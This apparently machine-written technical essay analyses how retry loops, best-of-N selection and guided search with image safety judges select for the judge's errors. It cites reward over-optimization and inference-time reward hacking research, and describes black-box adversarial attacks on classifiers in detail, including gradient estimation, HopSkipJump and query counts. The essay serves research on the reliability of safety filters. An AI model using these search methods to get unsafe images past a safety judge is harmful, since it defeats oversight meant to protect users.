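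They also built a small mathematical model, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets 87% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones right. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the probability that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and after two it is 3%. These numbers imply that 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third, and approaching the 63% rate for hard tasks. The pattern matches that of the mixed prompts above, except that the error rate stays below 100% because even the hard tasks sometimes yield a correct program.

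Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove two results about systems that collect a language model's successful attempts at maths problems and train the model on them. For a single problem, the share of accepted answers that are wrong does not depend on the number of attempts. But more attempts bring in problems that had no accepted answer before.

The proof treats the model's true success rate on a problem as unknown, with every value equally likely beforehand. If the verifier accepts one answer in N attempts, a larger N makes low success rates more probable, and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when the model rarely solves the problem. The expected share of accepted answers that are wrong therefore rises with every increase in N. Rao and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and misses wrong answers at the same rate on every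 problem.

They also tested the prediction with human reviewers. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and a program compared its final answers with the reference. Three mathematicians with doctorates then reviewed 300 of the answers the program accepted, without knowing how many attempts each problem had needed.

| Attempts needed | Accepted answers wrong, by human review |
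|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 answers in each group, the gap between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is hard to dismiss. The error rate itself is less certain than its upward trend. The paper's examples of wrongly accepted answers include correct results reached by broken reasoning, which a program that compares only final answers cannot catch. Two language models that reviewed larger samples found the same trend but far fewer errors, 24% and 13% in the last group. An operator who relied on either model to audit the loop would have seen at most half of the errors.

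None of these figures carries over directly to images. A maths problem that a model almost never solves is like a prompt whose images are nearly always unsafe. Such prompts clearly exist, but how common they are depends on what users ask for. They may be very rare in ordinary use. If so, the judge approves the first image for nearly every request, and the worrying cases are the few requests that go on to a fifth or sixth attempt.

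### More attempts or a better generator

The ceiling a/s depends on the generator as well as the judge. When Stroebl and colleagues gave weaker language models unlimited attempts to pass the basic HumanEval tests, several were still less accurate than GPT-4o was with a single unchecked attempt. Similarly, a generator with u = 30% and no judge would be safer than the earlier example with u = 90% and a redraw loop, where nearly half of the approved images were unsafe.

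A better generator may still have a higher miss rate. Using the same kind of programming data, Iyengar finds that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, pass the tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because a stronger model also makes far fewer mistakes, so the share of its accepted programs that are wrong can fall even as the miss rate rises.

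In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, ChatGPT's thinking mode also lowered u, the unsafe share of generated images, from 22.0% to 6.7%, while the image judge's miss rate rose from 12.7% to 23.1%. If the judge rejects 5% of safe images in both modes, the unsafe share of approved images falls from 3.6% to 1.7% with thinking mode. An operator comparing miss rates alone would choose the mode with the larger unsafe share of approved images.

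### When another attempt is worth making

If only successes count, more attempts always look better, so Stroebl and colleagues also penalized errors. In their calculation, a correct program earns 1 point, a wrong program that passes the tests loses a set number of points, and giving up scores 0. Even with no penalty for generating more programs, the best number of attempts was finite. When an error lost four times as many points as a success earned, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty for errors was high enough, the best number was zero, meaning that it was better not to use the model.

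When the penalty for a wrong answer was lower, the best number of attempts varied a good deal between models. The share of errors rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

The same calculation applies to the mixed prompts. First attempts give 361 safe images for every unsafe one, second attempts give 19, and third attempts give one. If an unsafe image does four times as much harm as a safe image does good, the second attempt is worth making and the third is not. If it does a hundred times as much, the loop should stop after the first rejection. If it does more than 361 times as much, the operator should not generate images for these prompts.

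A ratio of four is surely far too low for sexual images of real people. A retry cap that suits a programming assistant could therefore allow far too many retries for an image generator, even if the two systems' judges were equally accurate.

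## Choosing the highest-scoring image from many

A redraw loop accepts any image that passes, however narrowly. Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, which gives an advantage to any image that the judge overrates.

Best-of-N also always delivers an image, even if all N are unsafe. An operator who relies on it for safety needs to add a minimum score, below which the system delivers nothing.

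### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose each image has a true safety V, and the judge's score is U = V + X, where X is the judge's error. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations 1 and σ. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. If σ = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

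A rule in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shows how much of that score is real. On average, each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

E[V | U] = U / (1 + σ²).

True safety makes up half of the highest-scoring image's score when σ = 1, but only a fifth when σ = 2. With σ = 2, the highest-scoring of 100 images scores about 5.6, of which 1.1 is true safety and 4.5 is error.

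| N | True safety (σ = 1) | Error (σ = 1) | True safety (σ = 2) | Error (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

In this model, generating more candidates never makes the winning image less safe on average, but its score overstates its safety by a growing amount. With σ = 2, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the winning score by 3.8, of which only 0.8 is added safety and the rest is error.

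Suppose an image is unsafe when V falls below some cutoff. For a prompt with u = 10%, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations below the average, and the highest-scoring of 100 images is unsafe only about 0.4% of the time, even with σ = 2. For a prompt with u = 90%, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the highest-scoring image is unsafe about 26% of the time with σ = 1 and 57% with σ = 2. If the model is roughly right, best-of-N works very well on ordinary prompts and poorly on the worst ones.

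Choosing the highest-scoring image depends on how well the judge ranks images from the same prompt, and its published accuracy may overstate that ability. Iyengar measured how often a verifier scored a correct software fix above an incorrect one. It did so 79% of the time when the two fixes could come from different tasks, but 75% when they came from the same task. Easy tasks tended to get higher scores, which raised the first figure. Similarly, a judge that easily separates gore from landscapes may be worse at ranking a hundred versions of one battle scene.

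### When the largest errors win

Under the normal model, huge errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires both a safe image and an error that raises its score. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often. If the judge's errors follow one of these distributions, a single huge error can give an image the highest score, whatever the image shows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a rule that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. Raising the threshold is much like raising N. They proved that as the threshold rises without limit, the average quality of the kept outputs also rises without limit if the error is independent of true quality, the error's tail is thin enough, and quality has no upper bound. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality falls back to that of unselected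 output, even though the scores keep rising.

Suppose a judge ranks images perfectly, except that it gives an absurdly high score to one image in 1,000 at random. For a prompt with u = 10%, the highest-scoring of ten images is unsafe 0.1% of the time, because one of the ten must get an absurd score and that image must also be unsafe. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is unsafe 6.3% of the time. With still more candidates, this rate approaches 10%, the same as with no judge.

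*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem. It shows that if the chance of a score above x falls off roughly like e^(−x^θ), the winner's average score grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). But this bound on the winning score doesn't limit the share of it that is error. When θ is below 1, the tail is still heavy enough for Kwa and colleagues' result to apply, so a large enough N can remove the safety gain.

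Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found mostly thin tails. Thin tails alone are not enough, because their favourable result also assumes that the error is independent of quality. They give an example in which a scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. Its errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all of its highest scores go to middling outputs. A safety judge that was reliable on clear cases but erratic on borderline ones would similarly give most of its top scores to borderline images.

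They suggest bounding the score as one remedy for heavy tails. Many safety judges already do this. ShieldGemma 2's score, for example, runs from 0 to 1. Bounding prevents enormous errors, but the judge can still rate an unsafe image 0.999 safe, and best-of-N will choose that image if no other scores higher.

Iyengar proves what happens in the limit. As N grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the judge's precision at the very top of its scores. For images, divide the scores into bands and let R_b be the share of images in band b or lower, and q_b the unsafe share within band b. Then

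P(winner unsafe) = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × q_b.

The difference in brackets is the chance that the highest score among the N images lies in band b. Consider a judge with these scores for a prompt with u = 10%:

| Judge's safety score | Share of images | Unsafe share within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 45% |
| High | 79% | 0.6% |
| Very top | 1% | 50% |

If the system approves the upper two bands, the judge misses 10% of unsafe images and rejects 12% of safe ones. In a redraw loop, 1.25% of the approved images are unsafe, however many attempts the loop allows. In best-of-N, the same judge gives very different results:

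| N | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner unsafe | 10% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 32% | 50% |

Generating a few candidates helps because at least one will probably score above the low band. With many candidates, however, one will probably be in the very top band, which makes the result worse. A test on 500 images would include only about five from that band, so it could easily miss the problem.

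How often the highest-scoring candidate is correct varies a great deal in practice. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Iyengar found that the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the answer chosen by the same scoring method was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call. The MATH-500 results alone would have wrongly suggested that the method would help on GPQA too.

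### From over-optimization curves to a theory

Researchers had often seen selection go too far before Gao and colleagues measured it carefully in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the gold model. They then used the proxies to pick the best of N text answers and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

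They plotted the results against d, the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N. The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection shifts the output away from what the generator ordinarily produces. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

which rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The proxy's own score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. A fall is impossible in the model with independent normal errors, so the proxies' errors must have been heavy-tailed or related to quality.

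Later work explains how a judge with a small average error can produce such a curve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a chosen standard, such as always giving a good answer. Without constants and logarithms, and with quality measured from 0 to 1, the bound is

C/N + √(N × ε²).

C measures how rare good outputs are. If any of the prompt's safe images counts as good, C is 1/(1 − u), or 10 for a prompt with u = 90%. ε² is the judge's average squared error on the generator's ordinary output. As N grows, C/N shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output, but √(N × ε²) grows because the pool is also more likely to contain one of the judge's worst mistakes.

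For example, a judge with ε² = 0.0001 could be exactly right on 9,999 of every 10,000 images and completely wrong on the other one. Among 10,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that it gets at least one wrong. With C = 10 and this ε², both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, C/N is only 0.001, but the other term is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues prove only that some judges behave this badly. In their experiments, a small language model wrote answers to school maths problems, and they used each of four reward models to pick the best of 8,192. With the weakest reward model, accuracy fell 5.6% below that of a single unselected answer. With the other three, it rose by 4% to 13%. Choosing from thousands of candidates can therefore help if the judge is good enough. Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious selection rule,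 which prevents rare high scores from dominating and has a guarantee that does not weaken as N grows. It turned the weakest model's loss into a gain of about 1%, but made little difference with the two strongest.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible curves for true quality as selection becomes stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. They prove that the curve for best-of-N has at most one turning point, which would make the best N easy to find.

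The theorem is too broad as stated because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. In the three-band example, suppose one image in 100,000 scored above all the others and these rare images were all safe. The unsafe share of winners would fall, rise to about half, and then fall again once N reached the hundreds of thousands. A single turning point is guaranteed only under a further condition, such as true quality changing direction at most once as the judge's score rises.

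The useful number of candidates also depends on how much data the judge was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the divergence. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so N should grow roughly in proportion to M. A larger N either wastes effort or starts to select for the judge's errors.

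Under the same formula, when training data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of training comparisons, M, to its fourth power, so a judge trained on 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 candidates fit the formula closely, although for the smallest judges log M fitted about as well as its square root. The theory assumes normally distributed quality and the experiments used text, so the formula is not a reliable source of exact values of N for images.

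### When a second score picks the winner

An operator may use the judge only as a filter and choose among the approved images by another score, such as fidelity to the prompt. An image that the judge overrates may still be approved, but its inflated score doesn't make it more likely to be chosen from among them.

If an image's fidelity to the prompt is unrelated to its safety, the highest-scoring image is as likely to be unsafe as any other approved image. With u and m at 10% and f at 5%, that probability is about 1.2% for any N. But when a prompt asks for something close to what the policy forbids, the most faithful image may also be the most likely to violate the policy. Unsafe images that the judge missed are then more likely to score highest than safe ones.

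Suppose fidelity scores are normally distributed, and the unsafe images average one standard deviation higher than the safe ones. Among approved images with fidelity y, measured from the safe average, the odds of an unsafe image are

u/(1 − u) × m/(1 − f) × e^(y − 1/2).

The first two factors together give the odds from plain redrawing. The last is the advantage that fidelity gives unsafe images, and it grows rapidly with y. The most faithful of 100 images has a fidelity of about 2.5, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. Averaged over the possible winners, the chance of an unsafe winner is about 9% with 100 candidates and 16% with 1,000. The judge still misses only 10% of unsafe images, but choosing by the second score makes those misses more likely to win.

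Selecting for fidelity can also make the output safer. If a prompt asks for dolphins and one image contains accidental nudity, that image is probably less faithful to the prompt, so selecting for fidelity will discard it. An operator therefore has to check how fidelity and safety are related for each kind of prompt, especially those near the edge of the policy. An average over all traffic would mostly reflect prompts like the dolphin one.

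### A controlled test with robots

The closest controlled test of these ideas comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The simulated tasks had safety rules, such as not touching a nearby human hand. The robot attempted each of 60 cases (20 instructions at three levels of difficulty) ten times per setting.

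At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements, with N ranging from 1 to 75. A verifier simulated each one five steps ahead and gave it a safety score and a task-progress score. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest combined score, which weighted the two equally.

Khattar and colleagues introduced errors into the verifier while leaving the robot's world unchanged. One version added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. Two others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Rescoring the chosen movements with an accurate simulator let the researchers measure how much of each winning score was error.

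With position noise and N = 75, the chosen movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 and an accurate score of 0.020, so nearly nine-tenths of the predicted score was error. In the two versions with a faulty arm, error made up less than a fifth of the predicted score.

| | Safe completion | Any safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, faulty verifiers, pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
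| N = 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across all 60 cases, selection with a faulty verifier did not make the robot less safe. Violations fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance, while a perfect verifier more than halved them. The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

Results did get worse on some groups of tasks as N grew. On the hardest tasks near a human hand, with the over-responsive arm, safe completions fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The decline was similar with 18 repetitions per case instead of ten. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, but each figure comes from only ten episodes. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that over-optimization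 can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

Part of the study tested safety-first selection, in which the system discards every sequence with a predicted violation and picks the one with the best task score from the rest. Any unsafe choice is therefore a miss, meaning a violation the system failed to predict. The researchers applied this rule to saved decisions from 40 of the 60 cases, with position noise, using only the first N of the 75 candidates each time. The number of misses rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. There were at most 16,000 saved decisions, so misses made up roughly 1% of them.

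Stronger selection may not explain all of that rise. At N = 5, no candidate passed the filter in 268 decisions, so the rule chose nothing and the count left them out. At N = 75, there were no such decisions. If about a quarter of those 268 decisions ended in a missed unsafe choice at N = 75, they would account for the whole increase. This would be the same effect as in a redraw loop, where extra attempts on the most dangerous prompts turn refusals into deliveries.

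With the other two errors, selecting by the combined score always produced a choice, so no decisions dropped out. Missed unsafe choices still rose with N, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one, but overall violation rates at N = 75 were lower than with no selection. In some of these cases, a larger pool may have replaced a violation the verifier predicted with one it missed, which a filter based on the same verifier cannot remove.

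The robot figures are not reliable estimates for images. A robot makes up to 40 choices per episode, any of which can cause a violation, while an image system choosing among finished pictures makes one choice per request. The robot errors were also artificial, since they came from random position noise, whereas image judges repeat many of the same mistakes. The test used no vision-language judge or other learned verifier. The accurate simulator could determine what was unsafe, but for images that would take human reviewers, who sometimes disagree. The mechanism does carry over, because a larger pool of images also gives both good and overrated candidates more chances to be chosen. There seems to be no equivalent test of an image safety filter followed by a fidelity score.

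### Softer selection and recalibrated weights

If the highest score is the one most likely to be inflated, a system can avoid always taking it. Soft best-of-N chooses image i from the N candidates with probability

e^(λU_i) / Σ_j e^(λU_j),

where U_i is the judge's score. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on a judge that they had made deliberately wrong about the top 5% of its scores. With a well-chosen λ, true quality was about 10% higher than under ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 candidates.

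The hard part is choosing λ. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the setting at which further selection stops improving true quality, but it needs true quality scores for a sample of outputs. For images, people would have to provide those scores, and the sample would have to include enough of the rare images that the judge scores highest. Soft selection can also pick any candidate, even one the judge rates unsafe, so an operator would have to apply the safety threshold first.

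Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on the robot with N = 75 and four levels of sharpness. For each error, the table compares ordinary best-of-N with the sharpness level that performed best.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, ordinary → soft | Violations, ordinary → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arm | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Strong arm | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position noise | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

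Every change is in the right direction, but with 600 episodes per figure, each drop in violations could be due to chance. The comparison is also biased toward soft selection, because the sharpness was chosen on the same cases used for the results, and the best level differed between errors. With either faulty arm, soft selection achieved more safe completions than ordinary best-of-N did with a perfect verifier, so avoiding verifier errors cannot explain the whole gain. The verifier predicted only five steps ahead, so always taking its top choice may have been a poor strategy even when its predictions were accurate.

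The other remedy changed how much safety and task progress counted in the combined score. For each type of error, Khattar and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest average accurate score on saved decisions, then used them with soft selection. On the difficult tasks near a human hand, the new weights reduced violations to 4%, from 18% with ordinary best-of-N. Across all the test cases with the strong arm, violations fell only from 5.4% with equally weighted soft selection to 4.4% with the new weights. With the weak arm, violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%, and safe completions fell from 54.2% to 48.8%.

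With position noise, the safety score did so little to raise the average that its fitted weight was zero, and selection depended on task progress alone. Safe completions rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. An operator who tuned the weights on image safety and fidelity for average quality could likewise end up giving the safety judge no weight. A safety threshold that the tuning cannot change would prevent this, but unsafe images that the judge scores above the threshold would still get through.

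## Search guided by the judge's score

Best-of-N uses the judge's scores only after it has generated every candidate. A guided search uses them to decide what to generate next, so it can build on a partial success.

Suppose a judge gives its top score only to images with ten particular details, and each detail has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random image. Generating random images until one has all ten would take ten billion attempts on average. Now suppose the score shows how many of the details are present, and the search can change one detail at a time and keep each improvement. A random image already has about one of the details, and each of the other nine takes ten tries on average, so the search needs about 90 attempts. If the judge gives only a verdict, which changes when the last detail is added, the search can't identify the earlier improvements and again needs billions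 of attempts.

The arithmetic is the same whether the ten details make the image safe or only make the judge mistake it for a safe one.

### Finding a direction from scores

Most of what researchers know about such searches comes from attacks on image classifiers. In the usual test, the attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and makes small changes to the pixels until the label is wrong. The attacker can only submit images, each submission counting as one query, and read the classifier's output. Many of the tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

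The simplest method is to try a change and keep it if it helps. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) shifted the colour of a randomly placed square of pixels and checked whether the classifier's score for the correct class had fallen relative to the highest score for any other class. If it had, they kept the change; otherwise they undid it and tried another square. The squares shrank as the search went on.

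A search can also combine many small trials into an estimate of the best direction to move. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added a faint random pattern to the image, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the two scores. Let F(x) be the score that the search is trying to raise, δ_i one of n random patterns, and σ a small number that sets how faint the patterns are. The estimated direction is

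g = 1/(2nσ) × Σ_i [F(x + σδ_i) − F(x − σδ_i)] × δ_i.

If adding a pattern gives a score of 0.32 and subtracting it gives 0.29, the pattern gets a positive weight. If the two scores are equal, its weight is zero. The weighted sum of the patterns approximates the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The search changes the image slightly in that direction, reduces any pixel change that exceeds the attacker's limit, and repeats the process with new patterns.

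Each estimate takes 2n queries, far fewer than testing every pixel value separately. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values, and nudging each one up and down would take over half a million queries per step.

The method depends on small differences in the judge's scores. If the judge rounded its scores to one decimal place, 0.32 and 0.29 would both become 0.3, and the pattern would get no weight. Rounded safety scores, like those Google Cloud returns to developers, therefore give a search less information than exact ones.

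### Searching with only yes or no

A judge's verdict can show a search which way to change an image only near the boundary between approval and rejection, where some small changes are approved and others are rejected. Averaging the results of those changes shows which way the boundary lies. Farther away, every small change gets the same verdict.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, turned this into a search. They tried B small changes of size δ in random directions u_b and computed

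g = (1/B) × Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) × u_b,

where φ is +1 if the classifier gives the wrong label, as the attacker wants, and −1 if it doesn't. The search starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, made by mixing random noise into the original until the label changes. It finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between this image and the original. Then it estimates a direction, takes a step and returns to the boundary. With each round the altered image looks more like the original, while the label stays wrong.

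HopSkipJump therefore starts with an image that already fools the model and refines it. A safety loop that stops at the first approval would end before this kind of search could begin. Until then it would receive only rejections, which don't show how close an image came to approval. A loop that keeps changing an approved image, for example to match the prompt better while checking that the judge still approves, lacks this protection.

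### How many queries the attacks need

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, in three settings where the attacker saw the scores for all classes, the top label with its score, or the top label alone. When the attacker saw only the label, they built a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and recording how often the classifier still gave the label they wanted.

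*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares a rerun of Square Attack with the paper's own method, RIBA, using the same classifier and the same limit on pixel changes, 5% of the full range. RIBA trains a small network on the classifier's answers so far, then uses the network to choose the next change to submit.

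| Attack on Inception v3 | Information | Wrong label required | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, 2018 | All scores | One chosen at random | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Gradient estimate, 2018 | Top label and its score | One chosen at random | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Substitute score, 2018 | Top label | One chosen at random | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Square Attack, 2019 | All scores | Any | 99.7% | 24 |
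| Square Attack, rerun in 2026 | All scores | Any | 99.6% | 31 |
| RIBA, 2026 | All scores | Any | 99.2% | 66 |

The medians include only successful attacks. In the 2018 tests, hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. Much of the gap between the 2018 and 2019 query counts comes from the easier goal in 2019, since Square Attack succeeds if it produces any of 999 wrong labels. None of these counts carries over exactly to a safety judge, which gives only two answers, so turning a rejection into an approval means reaching a specific answer that is also the only alternative.

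Attacks that see only labels have become practical too. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump could fool ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, on half of the images while changing each pixel by at most 5.7% of its range. With 20,000 queries, it needed changes of at most 0.7%. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) set a limit of 3% on a different classifier and succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries and 93.9% within 5,000. RayS, a method from 2020, did almost exactly as well in the same test, so label-only attacks have improved little in six years. Forcing one chosen label was much harder, and worked on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, even with pixel changes of up to 20%.

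The counts depend heavily on the test. Yuan and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.2% of images within 5,000 queries at the 3% limit, but Chen and colleagues' own figures imply that it succeeded on more than half. The two studies used different classifiers and images, and perhaps different settings.

An attacker who already knows what tends to fool classifiers can skip most of the search. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports such an attack, which fooled ResNet-50 on every image with an average of 3.29 queries, compared with 244 for RayS. The attack allowed somewhat larger pixel changes, about 6% of the range. A low query limit protects a judge from a search that starts with no knowledge, but this result shows that the limit alone is weak protection.

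### How a safety loop differs from an attack

An attacker in these tests can set every pixel independently, whereas a safety loop can usually change only the noise or the prompt, which the generator turns into a natural-looking picture. This difference matters more than the number of attempts. Square Attack needed a median of one query against VGG-16, an older classifier, because its starting pattern of randomly coloured stripes fooled the classifier on most images before any search began. Limiting the attack to one attempt would therefore have helped little. But an image generator would almost never overlay such stripes on a picture by chance.

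Random draws limit how often a rare kind of image can be selected. If the generator makes that kind of image with probability p, the chance that N draws include at least one is at most Np. For an image that turns up once in a million draws, best-of-100 can select it in at most one in 10,000 batches, however highly the judge rates it. A guided search can exceed this limit because its later candidates build on earlier ones, as in the example with ten details.

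The generator's protection can therefore weaken as the search budget grows. A diffusion model starts from noise made up of many numbers, and a search that pushes them far from what a normal distribution would produce may yield pictures unlike the generator's usual output. Keeping the noise typical prevents this, but the search can still find natural-looking images that the judge misreads, such as harmless pictures with harmful captions, because the generator can already make them.

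Allowing only a few attempts also gives some protection. HopSkipJump uses about 100 queries for its first estimate of a direction, so a loop that stops after five images cannot use such a method, but one that generates several hundred images per request can.

The attacks also differ from a loop in what counts as success. An attacker who starts with a photograph of a lion needs the altered picture to still show a lion, so every success is an error by the classifier. A safety loop can succeed without an error, by finding a safe image. But when nearly all of a prompt's images are unsafe, almost every approval is an error, and the loop unintentionally selects images that fool the judge, as an attacker would. How much a loop differs from an attack in this respect depends on the prompt and the generator, not on the size of the budget.

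### Fooling images and recognisable objects

A search that raises a classifier's score may or may not change what people see in the picture. Two older experiments had opposite results.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images by a process modelled on evolution. For each class, a program stored the highest-scoring image so far. It made random changes to copies of the stored images and replaced a class's stored image whenever a new one scored higher. The images did not have to resemble photographs. Within 200 generations, a classifier of handwritten digits identified images that looked nothing like digits as particular digits, typically with 99.99% confidence.

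An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with images evolved pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although the search found images that it classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved images using small networks that draw symmetrical, repeating patterns. The median confidence rose to 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and people still could not recognise the objects. Restricting the search to regular patterns made the classifier easier to fool, so a generator does not protect a judge just by ruling out random static.

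The same drawing method can produce recognisable objects. People had used it on the website PicBreeder to breed images by choosing the ones they liked, and the classifier often recognised the results too. When images were selected by the classifier's confidence instead, the search found features that the classifier used to tell classes apart. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Removing some copies of a repeated feature often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the classifier was responding more to parts of objects than to their overall shape.

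Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. The retrained digit classifiers learned to recognise those images, but evolution produced new images that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, got recognisable objects from a classifier trained to withstand attacks. Ordinary training reduces a classifier's average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small change to each image and reduces the error on the altered version. In symbols, it minimises

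E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)],

where L measures the error on image x with correct label y, and δ ranges over the small changes allowed.

Santurkar and colleagues started with blurry random images that had roughly the colours of a class, then used the gradient to raise the classifier's score for that class. The resulting images looked like objects of that class. Nearly invisible changes no longer had much effect on the classifier, so the search had to make visible changes to raise the score.

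These images also show how a score can overstate quality. Santurkar and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. Their ImageNet images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But they scored 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 on a measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues call their samples "essentially adversarial examples", which would explain why a second classifier was so confident about them.

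The two experiments used different classifiers, starting images and search methods, so the contrast could have several causes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) makes a closer comparison. Changing an image to raise a robust classifier's score adds features that people associate with the class, while the same process with an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible, meaningless changes. The judge's robustness therefore seems to strongly affect which kind of image a search finds.

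Errors are also harder to find in more robust classifiers. Krone and colleagues' attack fooled an ordinary classifier of small images on every attempt, but it fooled an adversarially trained one on only 18 of 100 images, even with up to 10,000 queries allowed. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on the same kind of images, an attack limited to 5,000 queries forced a chosen label 81.0% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 5.7% of the time against an adversarially trained one.

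This protection mainly covers the kinds of changes a classifier was trained to withstand. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a digit classifier trained to withstand a small change to every pixel and tested it with attacks that limited the total size of the change instead, so a few pixels could change a lot. A standard attack with full access to the classifier and 100 restarts left it with 36.0% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 2.4%. Robust classifiers can also be inaccurate on ordinary images. The ImageNet classifier that produced Santurkar and colleagues' images was right only 45% of the time.

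A robust judge can also be consistently wrong if it relies on the wrong features. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn images of horses into images of zebras, one of their robust classifiers relied on features other than the animals, such as the background, and the method failed to give a meaningful result. A safety judge that associated hospital rooms with acceptable nudity could have the same weakness. A search guided by its score would add a recognisable hospital room and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

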